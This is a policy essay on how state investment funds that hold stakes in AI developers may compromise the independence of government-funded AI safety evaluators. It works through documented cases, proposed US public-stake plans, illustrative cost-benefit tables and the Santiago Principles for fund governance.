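# How state investment funds affect the independence of AI safety research

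## State investment funds, AI evaluators and the meaning of independence

A state investment fund is a pool of public money that a government uses to buy shares or other assets. Some of these funds now buy stakes in developers, the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. Many of the same governments also run or pay for evaluators, the bodies that test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. A state that does both has an ownership conflict, because it pays for or controls the evaluators whose test results could lower the value of its investment.

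There is little direct evidence on whether such a conflict changes what evaluators study, find and publish. People who argue about it tend to conflate three kinds of evidence that differ greatly in strength. One is documented interference, where someone is known to have changed or blocked a piece of work. Another is a documented conflict of interest, where the tie is on record but its effect is unknown. The weakest is an inference from other fields, such as credit rating, about what such ties usually do.

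### How a fund differs from a budget

A sovereign wealth fund invests national savings, often from oil or trade surpluses, mainly for return. The funds themselves wrote the official definition in 2008, and the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), an association of such funds, summarizes it in *What is a Sovereign Wealth Fund?* Under this definition, a central or sub-national government owns the fund, which holds some foreign financial assets and invests for financial ends. The definition excludes central bank reserves. It also excludes public pension funds because they ultimately belong to the policyholders.

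A strategic fund has both a financial aim and a policy aim, such as building up a domestic AI industry. *Strategic Investment Funds*, the World Bank's guide for governments setting one up, calls this a "double bottom line". Such funds invest mostly in unlisted companies, where private investors would hold back, and try to draw in commercial investors. The World Bank counted more than 30 new national funds of this kind since 2000, and its list also includes older ones, such as Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Some funds actively manage the companies they hold. Kazakhstan's Samruk-Kazyna, an example in the IFSWF's *Strategic Funds*, does this to try to make its companies more profitable before privatising them. The labels "strategic fund" and "sovereign wealth fund" overlap, since the IFSWF treats the first as a type of the second and many funds mix several purposes.

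State venture funds invest more narrowly, buying stakes in young companies and largely copying the methods of private venture capital. *Understanding Government Venture Capital*, an OECD working paper, describes how people from the private sector may manage a fund from outside, put their own money into it, invest alongside it, or sit on its supervisory board as experts. So the person who picks an AI company for the state may not be a civil servant.

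Governments ordinarily pay for science in two other ways. In one, a ministry spends a budget approved by the legislature and doesn't get the money back. In the other, a research council awards grants, usually after expert reviewers have compared proposals, and normally takes no share in any company. An investment fund leaves the state holding an asset whose price changes with the news. If an evaluator reports that a model can help people build weapons, the research council loses no money, but a fund that owns part of the model's developer may lose a lot.

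According to *Strategic Investment Funds*, politicians also threaten the funds in different ways: the danger for a sovereign wealth fund is that they drain it to cover budget shortfalls, and for a strategic fund that they influence which investments it makes. Political influence over investments looks like the worse problem for AI testing, because a minister who pushed a fund towards a particular developer has their own reputation at stake, as well as public money.

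### From a test to a safety claim

An evaluator begins with a question, such as whether a model could help a beginner break into a company's network. Its staff write tasks that simulate the real activity, run the model on them, and score the results. They often also attack the model's safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. This work requires computing power, test data, scoring tools and access to the model. That access may be limited to the model's inputs and outputs or include its internal workings.

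An evaluation shows how often one version of a system did particular things in a particular set-up, so a new version needs a new evaluation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply only within a stated boundary, which specifies the version, the permitted uses, the controls in place and anything the testers left out.

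A safety claim goes much further than a test score, because it is a public statement that a system's risk is acceptable or below some threshold. To make that claim from a test score, someone has to judge that the tasks fairly represented the danger, that the testers drew out the best the model could do, and that the threshold is in the right place. Pressure can influence any of these judgments without anyone changing a score. A report with no serious problems in it can therefore come from either a safe system or an undemanding test.

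Developers make most of these claims about their own systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) puts it more strongly: safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run or on outside testers that companies select. "Entirely" goes a little far, because governments test some models too. Evaluators come in three main kinds:

- **National institutes** are public bodies, usually inside a ministry or one of its agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, is the best-known.
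- **Non-profits** live on donations and grants. Transluce, an American one, refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a line of research off limits. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* also discloses that in 2025 it got 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations.
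- **Commercial testing firms** sell the work. Anthropic recently partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice, and Kalkar and colleagues already see tension over the publication of findings.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a hostile account of the non-profit evaluators, points out that many of them grew with donations from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in extinction risk from AI, and that the same people often appear on their boards and staffs. A state-funded evaluator therefore has to be compared with evaluators that have ties of their own, because there do not seem to be any without ties.

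### What independence consists of

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful recent definition of independence. An evaluation is independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. This includes undue influence from a government that funds the work. The paper adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and must be able to continue their work over time. An evaluator can meet some of these conditions but not others.

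For state money it helps to cut the idea along slightly different lines, following the order in which things can go wrong.

An evaluator's work begins with agenda-setting, the decision about which risks, systems and methods to study. This decision leaves few traces, because nobody has to suppress a finding about a system that nobody tested. Adan and colleagues looked at three joint exercises by the international network of national institutes and found cases of what they call "execution without design", where an institute runs tests that others have drawn up. Such an institute could run the tests carefully and still have no say in what it studies.

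Next, an evaluator has to reach findings and publish them. Reaching findings depends partly on resources. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and Britain led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. To publish, an evaluator needs a publication right, which is the contractual or legal power to release results without the consent of the funder or the developer. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for full editorial control and public release of findings, subject only to a time-limited process for redacting information such as trade secrets and private data.

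Funding also has to continue after an adverse finding, one that reports a danger or a failure in the system, because that is when a funder has most reason to end it. The same letter calls for funding arrangements that leave evaluators confident of their money even after they embarrass the company. Core funding, meaning money for an organisation's general running over several years, gives more of that confidence than funding for a series of single projects. Similarly, Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it runs, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will. They count free computing credits from a company as only partly under the evaluator's control.

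The letter's five conditions all concern companies, so an evaluator could meet all five even if its government owned a tenth of the developer it was testing.

### Actual and apparent influence

A tie has actual influence if it changes what the evaluator studies, finds or publishes. It has apparent influence if a reasonable outsider who knows of the tie cannot rule out such a change. Transluce's policy covers both, since it applies to relationships that could affect Transluce's findings or seem to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for public registers of auditors' financial stakes to prevent "either the appearance or the reality of conflict".

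Actual influence matters because it leads to wrong or missing results. It is also very hard to detect. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work on researchers who depend on industry's computers and models. These researchers may steer away from findings that would put their access at risk without anyone censoring them, which leaves no written order that could leak.

Even the appearance of influence can make an outside test less useful. People who cannot run the test themselves need to be able to rely on the result, and if they have good reason to doubt the tester, even an honest result does them little good. Anyone who dislikes a finding can also use the appearance of influence to discredit it. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a criticism of their associations rather than the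 quality of their tests.

The American government's own testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department and gets $10 million a year. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report of a plan to transfer three of its senior people there. Critics fear that findings will be altered or toned down to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The halt in publication is documented and already deprives readers of results, but no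 one has yet shown that a finding was altered.

### Two opening positions

One side holds that state money frees evaluators from the companies they test. Developers now mostly choose and pay their own testers, and Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies before 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many of those ratings turned out to be worthless. A publicly funded institute has no client to please, so it lacks this reason to be lenient.

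I find no serious answer to this as far as money goes, but money is only one of the things an evaluator needs.

An evaluator also needs access to the model it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. State funding is also not the only way to keep an evaluator from depending on its client. Kalkar and colleagues would rather charge developers a compulsory fee, pool the proceeds, and let a separate administrator choose the evaluator.

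The other side holds that a state which invests in AI is itself an interested party. This became a practical concern in the United States in July 2026. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating the idea that leading AI companies each give American sovereign funds 5% of their equity. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, noted that this raises a question about regulatory conflicts. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want a state shareholder as insurance against regulation. That is a guess, but the worry does not depend on who proposed the deal or why. Once the treasury gains when a developer's value rises, a damaging test result costs the treasury money.

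However, a 5% stake may be small beside the tax revenue, jobs and military advantage a government hopes to get from AI, so a state with no shares can still want favourable evaluations. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* noted in 2024 that the European Union's AI Office and Singapore's testing centre had to balance safety against promoting innovation and the use of AI. The pressure critics fear at CAISSI would likewise come through the chain of command and would not require a shareholding. A state that owns shares also has some reason to want to hear about dangers early, since a disaster would reduce their value far more than a bad report would.

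The two positions are compatible. Evaluators on a public salary don't have to please AI companies as customers, but they still have a reason to favor a company if the state that employs them owns part of it. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the state's stake and on whether the people who manage the stake can influence the people who run the tests.

### The four checks

Those are matters of fact that an outsider can often look up, and four checks cover them.

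1. **Who pays and who owns.** This check traces the evaluator's money to its source, asks who could cut it off after an adverse finding, and sets it beside the state's holdings in the developers under test.
2. **How the fund is governed.** Here the question is whether ministers can direct the fund's investments, and whether it discloses enough, by the published standards for such funds, for anyone to tell.
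3. **Who sets the agenda.** This one looks for the person or body that picks the risks, systems and methods, and for subjects that have gone missing.
4. **Who controls publication.** The last check asks who can delay, change or block a result, and whether the evaluator has a publication right that it could actually use.

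## First check: who pays the evaluator and what the state owns

A state's investments can affect an evaluator in four ways. The state's fund can give the evaluator a grant or an endowment. It can buy shares in a commercial testing firm. The fund and the evaluator can answer to the same minister. The state can also own shares in a developer whose models its own institute tests. A list of the evaluator's donors would reveal only the first of these, so the check has to cover owners and ministers too.

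Grants should appear in the evaluator's accounts and the fund's annual report. Shareholdings are listed in company registers and announcements of funding rounds. Government organisation charts show which minister is responsible for what. Comparing the fund's holdings with the list of models the institute has tested can show whether the institute has evaluated developers in which the fund owns a stake.

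It helps to trace each owner back at least one more step, because funds often invest through vehicles with unfamiliar names. IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026), a regular Spanish survey of such funds, reports that Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala and the technology group G42 launched MGX in March 2024 to invest in AI. A search for Mubadala's name alone would miss MGX's investments in OpenAI.

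### Grants and endowments

Outside Britain, no state investment fund is known, as of December 2026, to have given a grant or endowment to a body that tests advanced AI for danger. Governments pay for their testing institutes out of ordinary budgets, and the non-profits are funded mainly by private money.

The closest example is in Abu Dhabi, where G42 and Microsoft launched a foundation for responsible AI in early 2025. G42 is close to the state, and Mubadala is one of its shareholders. But G42 is a technology company that develops AI itself, and the foundation's announced purpose was to promote standards and good practice. The foundation's money therefore comes from AI developers, and most of its work is not testing.

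Sovereign wealth funds could shape AI safety research through their grants, but there is no known case yet. If one appears, the terms of the funding will matter more than the amount. An outright endowment would protect the evaluator better than a yearly grant, unless it consisted of shares in a developer, because the evaluator would then lose money when it published bad news about that company.

### Shares in testing firms

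Singapore has the clearest example. Temasek, an investment company owned by the Singaporean government, lists a testing firm called Resaro among the ventures it has set up. Resaro's *Investing in Trustworthy AI* describes the firm as an "independent, third-party AI assurance provider" and, a few lines later, names Temasek as its founder. IMDA, the government agency that regulates Singapore's media and promotes its digital industry, describes Resaro in nearly the same words in a directory. Resaro is also a premier member of the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up to promote AI testing, and Resaro joined the foundation's pilot scheme for testing firms.

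"Independent" here presumably means independent of the client whose system is being tested, which is the usual sense in the testing trade. It is harder to call Resaro independent of Temasek or of Temasek's other companies. Resaro has a partnership with Temus, a digital services company that Temasek also established. Temus helps clients turn pilot projects into working AI systems, and Resaro supplies testing as part of that work. A client could therefore buy a system from one company Temasek established and the test of that system from another.

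This conflict of interest is documented but fairly modest. No one has reported Temasek altering a Resaro result. An outsider would want to know how much of Resaro Temasek still owns, whether it appoints directors, and how much of Resaro's income comes from companies in which Temasek has shares. If most of Resaro's customers have no ties to Temasek, a patient state shareholder may even make it easier for the firm to report a bad result and risk losing the client.

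Arena is a looser fit. This American company ranks AI models by showing people pairs of answers and asking which they prefer. The University of California's investment office co-led its $100 million first funding round in 2025. That office invests a public university's pensions and endowment, and the sovereign funds' own definition excludes public pension money. Arena's rankings also mostly measure what people like, so they are of little use for judging what a model could do if misused. Because Arena sells evaluations to some of the companies it ranks, its customers seem a bigger concern than its public shareholder.

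### One minister over both

In the United States, the Commerce Department both runs CAISI and invests in private companies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists it among the departments that have made deals with private companies involving shares, loans, revenue sharing or voting rights. Many of these deals are in minerals, semiconductors and quantum computing. Zuckerman names the chipmakers Intel and GlobalFoundries among the government's holdings. Neither company trains the kind of model that CAISI tests, so an adverse finding would currently do little harm to the department's investments.

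In 2025 President Trump ordered Commerce and the Treasury to draft plans for a sovereign wealth fund. If Commerce ran a fund with shares in AI developers, the commerce secretary would be responsible for both the fund's returns and CAISI's budget.

France has a similar overlap at a higher level of government. It set up its evaluation institute, INESIA, in early 2025 as an arrangement between existing public laboratories and agencies. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for business steer it jointly. The prime minister's office also oversees France 2030, a large state investment programme that partly funds AI. The public investment bank Bpifrance, which handles some of that programme, answers in part to the economy ministry.

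A shared minister is only a weak tie between a fund and an institute, because any two public bodies have a common superior at some level. A prime minister has many concerns besides one company's share price, while a junior minister for AI who runs both the fund and the institute has far fewer. It therefore helps to find the lowest official responsible for both and ask how much of that official's reputation depends on the investments doing well.

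### Shares in developers

Most of the money goes into developers. According to IE University, sovereign wealth funds made 391 direct investments in the eighteen months to December 2025, in deals worth a total of $404 billion. In the previous eighteen months, they made 473 investments, in deals worth $211 billion. Information technology was the largest sector, at $97.5 billion.

These figures can overstate what the funds themselves spent. Where several investors joined a deal, the survey usually counts the full size of the deal, because the funds rarely disclose their own share. If a fund put $500 million into a $10 billion round, the total goes up by $10 billion. The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026) reports, citing the data firm Global SWF, that state-owned investors put $66 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025, including $12.9 billion from Mubadala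 and $6 billion from Kuwait's fund. That figure looks closer to what the states themselves spent, but "digitalisation" includes much that has nothing to do with advanced models.

Individual deals are more useful for this check because they link specific states to specific developers. In IE University's data, MGX took part in two OpenAI deals of $6.6 billion each, in October 2024 and October 2025, and was the only sovereign fund in either. It also joined a $6 billion round for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in November 2024, alongside the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and Oman's fund. QIA and GIC, the fund that invests Singapore's reserves, both joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025.

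The funds kept investing in AI companies in 2026. The CFA Institute notes that GIC led a $30 billion round for Anthropic in February, and Brandsit's *Government funds are investing more and more heavily in AI* reports that QIA and MGX took part in a $20 billion round for xAI.

Outsiders can't calculate a percentage stake from these numbers, but the company's valuations give a sense of scale. The September 2025 round valued Anthropic at $183 billion, so each $1 billion invested bought a little over half a percent of the company. By May 2026, according to Caproasia, investors valued it at $965 billion, and GIC was still one of them.

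The funds also tend to invest late. IE University found that, of 1,171 venture deals with sovereign backing between 2020 and 2025, only 3% were investments in a future billion-dollar company before it reached that value. By contrast, sovereign funds had backed 62% of the private companies worth more than $50 billion. National institutes most want to test the biggest developers, and a government that wanted a small, safe-looking stake in AI would end up owning part of those same companies.

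Not all of these holdings create an ownership conflict. Neither Qatar nor the United Arab Emirates was a founding member of the international network of national institutes in 2024, and the American and British institutes that test OpenAI's models do not answer to Abu Dhabi. So the largest Gulf stakes are a weaker example than their size suggests. Four other countries combine owning and testing more closely:

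- Singapore owns part of Anthropic through GIC, and its national institute has led joint tests with other countries. The conflict is live whenever that institute tests one of Anthropic's Claude models.
- France owns part of Mistral, its leading developer, through Bpifrance. IE University treats Mistral as the clearest expression of Bpifrance's approach of backing national technology champions. Bpifrance generally takes small positions: adding all its deals raises the survey's count from 391 to 618, but the total value only from $404 billion to $404.6 billion. Mistral is still a company whose success French governments care about, whatever the size of the stake.
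- China has invested in AI companies through state-backed venture funds for more than a decade, and these investments often give the government a say in decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Since 2023 Chinese regulators have also required security assessments before most chatbots can open to the public. Much of that assessment concerns political content, but it is the plainest case of a state examining products that it partly owns.
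- Britain launched a £500 million AI venture fund in 2026 and runs one of the leading institutes.

Such a stake can also bias testing in a less discussed way. An institute usually tests several competing developers. If the state owns shares in one, it has some reason to welcome an adverse finding about a rival, particularly a foreign one. Readers should therefore be as careful with a harsh report about a competitor as with a clean report about the company the state has invested in.

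The table sets out the cases outside Britain. The last column gives the fact that would do most to strengthen or weaken each one.

| Tie | Case | What is known | What to find out next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant or endowment to an evaluator | None known | Abu Dhabi's foundation has corporate founders, G42 and Microsoft | Whether any fund becomes a donor to a body that runs tests |
| Shares in a testing firm | Resaro, Singapore | Temasek founded it | Temasek's present stake and its share of Resaro's customers |
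| Shares in a testing firm | Arena, United States | A public university's investment office co-led a funding round | How much developers pay Arena |
| Same minister | Commerce Department, United States | It houses CAISSI and has made investment deals with companies | Whether it acquires shares in a developer |
| Same minister | INESIA, France | The prime minister's office and economy ministry have a hand in both testing and investment | Who decides INESIA's budget |
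| Shares in a tested developer | GIC and Anthropic, Singapore | GIC has joined several funding rounds | Which Claude models Singapore's institute tests |
| Shares in a tested developer | Bpifrance and Mistral, France | Bpifrance is a shareholder | Which Mistral models INESIA tests |
| Shares in a tested developer | State venture funds, China | The state invests in developers and assesses chatbots | Which assessed companies it part-owns |

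None of these cases includes documented interference with a result.

### American plans for a public stake

American politicians have proposed far larger stakes than these. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the Treasury 50% of every company with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. The companies would issue new shares to the Treasury, halving existing shareholders' stakes. The bill's definition of an AI business covers data centres, computing equipment, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10^25 operations, so it would include all the leading American developers.

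A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would control the shares. The president would appoint the members from lists that congressional leaders draw up, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Members could not own shares in AI companies. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would vote the government's shares, publish those votes every quarter and appoint as many directors to each company as the government's stake allowed.

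The bill gives this commission several goals, including public safety and financial solvency. It also protects the fund's directors from legal challenge if they put those goals ahead of the company's profits. Sanders told reporters that he wants the public to be able to stop harmful AI projects, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A shareholder with half the votes could insist that a developer hand over its model for testing, which most national institutes cannot do. If access is the main obstacle to good evaluation, that is a serious point in favour of public ownership.

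The payments to the public, by contrast, would give voters a visible reason to want high valuations, though a bad report on one company would barely change the payments. Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs. Sanders estimated that people would at first get about $1,000 each, which, with some 340 million Americans, implies a fund worth nearly $7 trillion. If the government owned half of a developer worth $965 billion and the developer's value fell by 4%, the fund would lose about $19 billion, and each person's yearly payment would fall by less than $3.

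Critics of the bill expect the government to protect what it owns. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the state would gain an incentive to make sure these companies never fail. The American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* predicts that a government shareholder would shield established companies from competition. The bill partly addresses these concerns by forbidding the use of the fund to rescue a failing AI company. But a government can also protect a company without spending money on it, for example by making a safety test lenient.

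CAISSI would then be testing companies that the state half owned. It has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and both companies meet the bill's conditions. The commission would sit in the Treasury and CAISSI in Commerce, so the president would be the lowest official with authority over both. This would separate them somewhat, but less than the structure suggests while the White House takes a close interest in CAISSI's staff. Roll Call wrote in June that the bill was unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress.

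President Trump's own idea is much vaguer. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the industry. The Congressional Research Service noted that the White House had released no details as of July, so it is not known who would hold or vote the shares. The same is true of the 5% stakes that Sam Altman reportedly suggested. Under either plan, CAISSI would be testing part-owned companies unless it stopped testing the leading American developers. The research service's advice to Congress covers fair distribution, competitiveness and incentives for innovation, but not who would test the companies afterwards.

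Anthropic's pledge of October 2026 gives the government nothing, although it sounds similar. Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to its stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The first 5% would be worth about $48 billion at the May valuation. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Three days after the pledge, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money.

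This fund would therefore not lead to CAISSI testing a part-owned firm, but it could create a problem for non-profit evaluators. Anthropic mentions large donations to traditional non-profits as one possible use of the fund. An evaluator that accepted such a donation would have a donor whose wealth consisted of shares in a company the evaluator tests, and a 4% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost that donor about $1.9 billion. This private ownership conflict would be worse than most of the state ones, because the fund would have few other assets to offset the loss.

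### What an adverse finding costs the owner

Suppose a state fund worth $500 billion owns 0.5% of a developer also worth $500 billion, a stake of $2.5 billion. If the state's institute publishes an adverse finding and the developer's value drops by 4%, the fund loses $100 million.

These figures are invented, but they show why people can disagree about the same holding. The loss is ten times CAISSI's yearly budget, so an official who compared only those two numbers might well decide that the evaluator was expensive to have. Yet $100 million is 0.02% of the fund, far less than a fund of that size gains or loses on an ordinary day, so its managers might not notice the loss.

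A more ambitious reply to the conflict argument is that a diversified state should actively want true findings, including about which of its companies pose a risk. It owns small stakes in many companies, and an AI accident could hurt all of them. It also pays for much of the damage outside its portfolio, through emergency services, health care and lost tax.

Publishing pays for the state when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *C* is the loss from publishing, *D* is the damage an accident would do to the state, and *p* is the chance that publishing prevents that accident. Suppose an accident would halve the developer's value and take 1% off everything else in the fund. For the 0.5% stake, *D* is $1.25 billion plus just under $5 billion, or about $6.2 billion. Publishing then pays if it has at least a 1.6% chance of preventing the accident.

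The next table repeats the calculation for larger stakes in the same developer. The last column adds $50 billion of public costs outside the fund.

| Stake | Value of stake | Loss from a 4% fall | Loss as share of fund | Chance needed, counting only the fund | Chance needed, with public costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.5 billion | $100 million | 0.02% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 5% | $25 billion | $1 billion | 0.2% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
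| 50% | $250 billion | $10 billion | 2% | 7.8% | 5.6% |

The reply works well when the state's stake is small. A state that counts all its costs should then publish even if publishing has only a one in 500 chance of preventing the accident. If the state owns half the company, that chance has to be about one in 18. It would still want to publish a finding that was likely to avert a disaster. The problem is with worrying results whose consequences nobody can predict, which are what most evaluations produce.

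The larger gap in the reply is that it gives little reason to think a state owner will let its evaluator publish. It is a fairly good argument that the state will let the evaluator investigate, because a diversified state wants to know about a danger. But the state could then tell the developer privately, have the fault repaired and avoid the fall in price. That would suit it very well as a shareholder. Users, other investors and other governments would not learn of the danger, though, and nobody could check whether the repair had worked.

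A fund's reason to object to a report also depends on what the report finds. If the finding concerns only one developer, customers may move to its competitors, and a fund with stakes in several developers can recover some of its losses. QIA has invested in both Anthropic and xAI, and MGX in both OpenAI and xAI. A fund spread across the AI industry therefore has little reason to object to such a report. It has much more reason to object to a finding that every leading model has the same dangerous ability, because it can't offset its losses in this way. That kind of finding is probably also more important for public safety.

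Timing can also make a small loss matter. If a finding is true, the share price may well fall eventually, so a fund that plans to hold its shares for thirty years gains little from a delay. But shares in a private company get a new price only when it raises money or somebody sells. A fund that hopes to sell at a stock-market listing next month has a strong interest in the bad news coming out after the sale.

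Governments do not add up costs and benefits as one person would, though the argument so far assumes they do. The savings from an avoided accident are spread over many ministries and years, and no one gets credit for them. The $100 million loss appears in one fund's accounts this year, under the name of whoever chose the investment. The size of the fund is therefore more informative than the wealth of the state behind it. A loss of $100 million is 0.005% of Norway's $2.1 trillion fund, and 0.2% of MGX even if it reaches its $50 billion target. It would be 2% of a $5 billion strategic fund that had put half its money into this one developer, and the manager would have to explain the loss to the minister.

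## Second check: how open and well governed the fund is

A state fund's losses are more likely to lead to interference with an evaluator if ministers choose the investments. A minister who chose to invest in a developer has a personal reason to dislike bad news about it, and may also have authority over the people running the tests. Professional managers have less reason to interfere and usually lack the power to. This check covers whether ministers can direct the fund, and whether the fund publishes enough for an outsider to tell.

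### The Santiago Principles

The main standard for sovereign wealth funds is the Santiago Principles, a set of 24 voluntary rules meant to reassure the countries where the funds were investing. IPE (2008), a magazine for pension investors, reported growing concern in those countries that the money could threaten national security or serve non-commercial motives.

Twenty-six countries with state investment funds formed the International Working Group of Sovereign Wealth Funds in the spring of 2008, with the International Monetary Fund as its secretariat. David Murray, the chairman of Australia's Future Fund, led the drafting of the *Santiago Principles*, which the group agreed in Santiago, Chile, and published that October. Countries that receive the investments, such as Germany and the United States, gave their views, but the governments that own the funds wrote the rules. The stated aims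 of the *Santiago Principles* include reducing "protectionist pressures".

Members state only that they have implemented the principles or intend to, and their national law takes precedence. A footnote adds that some or all of the principles may not be relevant to a fund's domestic assets. This exemption is awkward for AI because a government usually cares most about the developer it backs at home. Domestic investment is also growing. Global SWF's *2025 GSR Scoreboard* (2025), a yearly rating of state-owned investors, found that funds that may invest both at home and abroad put 38% of their new money into their own countries in the first half of 2025, up from an average of 27% over the previous five years.

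Every three years, each full member of the IFSWF, the association that now looks after the principles, describes in a self-assessment how it applies them. Nobody audits or scores the answers. Funds can also leave. Norway's did in 2016, and by 2025 the members managed about half of the world's sovereign wealth, down from three-quarters in 2008. Global SWF's *Call for Action* says the association has a potential conflict of interest because it took $1.1 million in fees in 2022 from the funds whose standards it promotes. Global SWF is hardly neutral itself, since it runs a competing assessment and sells data and consulting to the same industry.

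Several of the principles are still useful to someone judging an evaluator. Principle 2 requires a fund to state its purpose clearly and publicly. Principle 19.1 requires it to set out in its investment policy, and publish, any non-financial considerations that affect its investment decisions. The working group's examples are mostly funds that avoid certain investments for ethical or religious reasons, but the wording also covers a fund with orders to build up a national AI industry. If the fund publishes that aim, outsiders know it has more than money at stake when a national champion fails a test.

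Principles 6, 9 and 16 cover the fund's independence from ministers. Under them, the government sets the fund's broad aims but stays out of decisions about particular investments, and the fund publishes how this separation works. The commentary on principle 9 gives several ways to achieve this separation, including a separate body with its own board, management by the central bank, or outside managers who choose the investments for a fee.

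A fund that follows all of this still has a financial interest in the success of the developers it invests in. Under principle 19, it should seek the best return for the risk, and under principle 21, it should use its shareholder votes to protect the financial value of its holdings. Independence mainly keeps the fund's interest from influencing the evaluator through the minister. The fund could still pressure an evaluator directly if it paid for the evaluator's work.

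In its comments on principle 4.2, written with economic policy in mind, the working group expects a fund, in general, to spend money directly only on its own running costs. Money for other public purposes should go into the national budget for the government to spend. On a strict reading, a sovereign wealth fund should not give grants to evaluators at all. Sending the money through the budget would protect an evaluator fairly well from the fund, which could not choose the recipient or threaten to stop paying. But the evaluator would then depend on a ministry, as most national institutes already do.

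### Unpublished test results

Principle 20 applies most directly to AI testing. It bars a fund from seeking or exploiting "privileged information or inappropriate influence by the broader government" when it competes with private investors. The working group's example is privileged access to market-sensitive information, and an evaluator's unpublished results are market-sensitive.

National institutes often test AI models before release. If the testers find that a model can help people carry out serious cyberattacks, they may tell the developer and a few officials weeks before they publish the finding, if they publish it at all. Meanwhile, the officials know something about the company that investors do not. In the invented example in the last section, an adverse finding cost a fund $100 million. If the fund had sold its stake a week earlier, the buyer would have taken that loss.

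Most funds could not sell a large stake in an unlisted company that quickly, but they could use the information when the company next raised money. The lead investor in a funding round usually negotiates the price, and GIC has led one of Anthropic's rounds. A state fund that led a round after seeing the government's test results would know more than the other investors about what they were buying. There is no known case of this happening, in Singapore or elsewhere.

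The information can also be good news for a shareholder. A test for dangerous abilities partly measures how capable the model is, and a model that finds security flaws much better than its rivals may sell well. So a fund could profit by buying after a worrying result as well as by selling.

A leak to the fund could harm investors who trade against it and could also leave a national institute unable to test AI models. A developer that suspects its test results will reach a state shareholder has a reason to refuse the institute access to its models, especially if the state also owns part of a competitor.

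Principle 20 is too weak to prevent such a leak. It forbids the fund from seeking or exploiting the information, but it does not forbid officials from passing it on. It also does not require the fund to show how it keeps the information out. A fund under the same government as an evaluator needs a barrier that stops it from receiving the evaluator's unpublished results.

The barrier has to separate the people who receive early results from the people who invest. It cannot keep all results inside the evaluator, because ministers and security officials may need early warning of a danger. The evaluator would keep a record of everyone who sees a result before publication, and nobody on that list could take part in the fund's decisions about the developer until the result was public. If one minister oversees both bodies, that minister would have to recuse themselves from those decisions.

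A ban on dealing in the developer's shares is hard to design. If the fund stopped dealing only after a bad result, the halt would reveal the result, so the ban would have to run from the start of testing until publication, whatever the testers find. Large developers now release models so often that such a ban might almost never end. A fund with big AI holdings may do better with one of the arrangements under principle 9, in which an outside manager makes the decisions under standing instructions and has no contact with anyone who has seen the results.

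A fund with a seat on a developer's board may learn about a safety problem before the state's own testers do. Under the commentary on principle 21, such a director is expected to represent the interests of all the shareholders, which may mean keeping quiet. A strict barrier between the fund and the evaluator would make a warning even less likely to get through, so the barrier should stop test results from reaching the fund but still let the fund report dangers to the evaluator.

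### How the scoring systems work

Because the funds' self-assessments are not scored, outsiders have built three scoring systems, all based mainly on what a fund makes public.

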